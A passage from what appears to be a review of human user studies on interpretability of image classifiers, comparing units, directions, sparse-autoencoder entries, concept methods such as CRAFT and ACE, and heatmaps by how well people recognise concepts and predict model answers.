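| ResNet-50, shortcut reduced | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 | 37% |
| VGG-16, shortcut reduced | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 | 19% |

All three gains are statistically significant, but people already scored far above chance with units. Suppose people recognise the pattern in a share $k$ of the trials and guess in the rest. Their accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$, so 76.2% with units means they recognised the pattern in 52% of trials, and 85.1% with directions means 70%. By this estimate, directions let people recognise the pattern in a further 18% of trials in the experiment with the largest gain, and in about a further 9% in each of the others.

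People may score above 50% on this task without understanding what a unit or direction responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the original task with reference images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the contrast images helped them rule out one of the photographs. Nobody has measured this baseline for directions. If it is higher than for units, part of the gain in the first experiment came from the shortcut of ruling out a photograph with the contrast images. The gain in the second experiment is more convincing because it was larger even though the shortcut was harder to use.

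People also understood directions better in deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For units it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 80 units per network, the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance, so the VGG-16 result is weak evidence that depth matters more for directions than for units. Deeper layers respond more to parts and objects and less to simple textures, so directions might help most with parts. But Colin and colleagues didn't sort the patterns into textures and parts, so we can't tell from their experiments.

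A pattern that people recognise easily explains little if it doesn't affect the model's output. Colin and colleagues therefore measured the importance of every unit and direction as gradient times input, using the 300 images that activate it most. In ResNet-50, units and directions were about equally important to the class score, and in VGG-16 the directions were slightly more important. So the gain in recognition didn't come from choosing patterns that matter less to the class score.

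The choice between units and directions also changed the comparison of the two networks. With units, people did about equally well on both. With directions, they did better on ResNet-50, at 85.1% against 81.5%. Colin and colleagues attribute this to more superposition in ResNet-50. Their evidence is a measure of how closely a direction $d$ in a layer of $p$ units resembles a single unit:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

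Here $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the non-negative weights, and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the direction's length. The measure is 1 for a single unit and 0 for an equal mixture of all units. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction that weights 195 units equally would score 0.40, and one that weights 166 equally would score 0.45. The directions in both networks thus combine many units, with somewhat more in ResNet-50. This is compatible with superposition but doesn't prove it, as is also true of polysemantic units.

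Colin and colleagues name several limits of their study. They tested only two networks, both convolutional. They learned each dictionary of ten directions from images that activate one chosen unit, so the results may not hold for a large dictionary learned from a whole layer. They also only partly removed the shortcut. For example, a unit that responds to fish scales has mostly fish in its reference images, so if the contrast images show dogs, a participant can solve the trial by looking for a fish.

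### Pointing at concepts and telling them apart

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also tests entries from large dictionaries. Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 people. Participants studied nine photographs that strongly activate an entry, along with heatmaps of where it is active and a generated image. They then clicked where they expected the entry to be active in a single new photograph, so they could not answer by ruling out a second one. A score of 50 means the entry's activity at that place is average for the photograph, and 100 means it is at its highest.

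The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP, another model trained on captioned images. Models whose entries were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The researchers suggest that a compact region, such as an object part or a patch of texture, gives people something specific to look for. The correlation is based on only six models, and the experiment did not include single units for comparison.

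People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. When participants described entries in their own words, they were most confident about DINOv2's entries, which had the lowest pointing score. In the caption experiment, workers were also often confident in wrong readings of heatmaps.

Other experiments test whether people can tell a class's concepts apart. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops from one class, four from the same concept and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For sub-concepts from an earlier layer, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, but only the lay people's improvement was significant. Both groups did far worse than the participants in ACE's odd-one-out test, who were right 99% of the time.

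*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list typical attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation network outlines these attributes in images, and the method computes a direction from the outlined pieces. In a user study, 58 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD.

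Many of ConEx's concepts are object parts that people already have names for, which probably helps people understand them. For the same reason, good matches don't show that the classifier itself separates these parts. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, since ACE reached only 43% when Grobrügge and colleagues used a similar task.

### Predicting the model's answer

Someone who recognises every concept in an explanation may still not know how the model combines them. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers. The 1,150 participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images, and repeated the process twice with further images. The new images had no heatmaps, because a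 heatmap could have given away the answer without teaching participants how the model works.

The researchers used three tasks with two classes each:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and half of the answers shown were wrong.
- **Leaves.** The two plant families can't be told apart by the shape of the leaf, so participants had to notice details such as the veins and the margin.
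- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** These came from ImageNet, and an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified half of the images.

Fel and colleagues later followed the same procedure for *CRAFT* and ACE. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for some of the methods.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
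| Gradient heatmap | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Heatmaps helped on the first two tasks. Grad-CAM was best for huskies and wolves, where people only needed to see that the evidence lay in the background. Plain gradients hardly helped there but were among the best for leaves, where the evidence is fine detail. Another group saw maps computed from the photographs without the model. They did about as well as people with no explanation, so the benefit didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

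No heatmap helped people with the fox task. Colin and colleagues found that, across the tasks, heatmaps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. They also found that lower faithfulness, as measured by the usual deletion test, did not explain the failure on foxes. They concluded that people sometimes need to know what the model responds to as well as where.

Concepts should supply this missing information, and they did for huskies and wolves. People who saw CRAFT's concepts with maps predicted 94.5% of the classifier's answers, 12 points more than people who saw Grad-CAM. About 10 of those points came from the maps, since people who saw only the concepts did little better than those who saw Grad-CAM. For leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap was about one point, too small to mean much with roughly 30 people per heatmap group.

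CRAFT also failed on the fox task. People who saw its concepts were right 52.2% of the time, against 59.9% for people without any explanation, and ACE did worse still. If heatmaps fail because they don't show what the model detects, concepts should have had their clearest advantage here. Perhaps the concepts for the two foxes also looked too similar, or 15 examples were too few for people to learn how the model weighs the concepts. Either way, the result contradicts any general claim that concepts make a model predictable.

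The comparison is also weak because Fel and colleagues reused the earlier scores for heatmaps and for no explanation, instead of randomly assigning people to heatmaps or concepts within one experiment. It also provides little evidence about textures and parts separately, since CRAFT's large gain came on a task about backgrounds. Heatmaps worked nearly as well as CRAFT on the leaf task, which involves veins and margins and is closer to textures and parts.

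### How many concepts people can use

A list of concepts also takes effort to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people photographs of scenes with explanations made up of 8, 16 or 32 weighted concepts, depending on their group. Participants marked which concepts were present, and a program added up the weights to score each of four possible scenes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

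| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the model's answer scored highest after participants marked the concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would give the model's answer, so participants could score below 100% only by misjudging which concepts were present. The small advantage over example images is uncertain because individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

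When participants could choose between more accurate and shorter explanations, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. Sparse autoencoders can easily exceed this. Klotz and colleagues allowed 32 active entries per vector in most of their tests, and an image has many patches. An analyst must therefore omit most of the active entries to produce a readable explanation. The concepts in the experiment already had names, and people would probably find unnamed dictionary entries harder to use.

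### Concepts and heatmaps together

Some recent studies test adding heatmaps to concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, a 2025 user study, experts who worked with concepts and could intervene on them reached 75% accuracy, and those who also saw heatmaps reached 81.7%. The sample was too small for the difference to be significant (p = 0.09), but the difference is in the same direction as the benefit of CRAFT's maps.

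Maps can also weaken an explanation if people don't believe them. *LLEXICORP* (2025) combines descriptions of concepts with maps of where they occur. Participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time, and less often for concepts ranked lower in importance. When they accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted area, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show whether anyone understood the model better.

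One medical experiment tested prototypes, which are typical examples that a model compares with a new image. Like concepts, prototypes show which features the model uses across many images. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes the experiment, in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with prototypes. For a decision about one patient, knowing where the evidence is in the image may matter more than knowing how the model works in general.

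The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes another experiment, in which ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with prototype explanations as well. The explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model. Some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.
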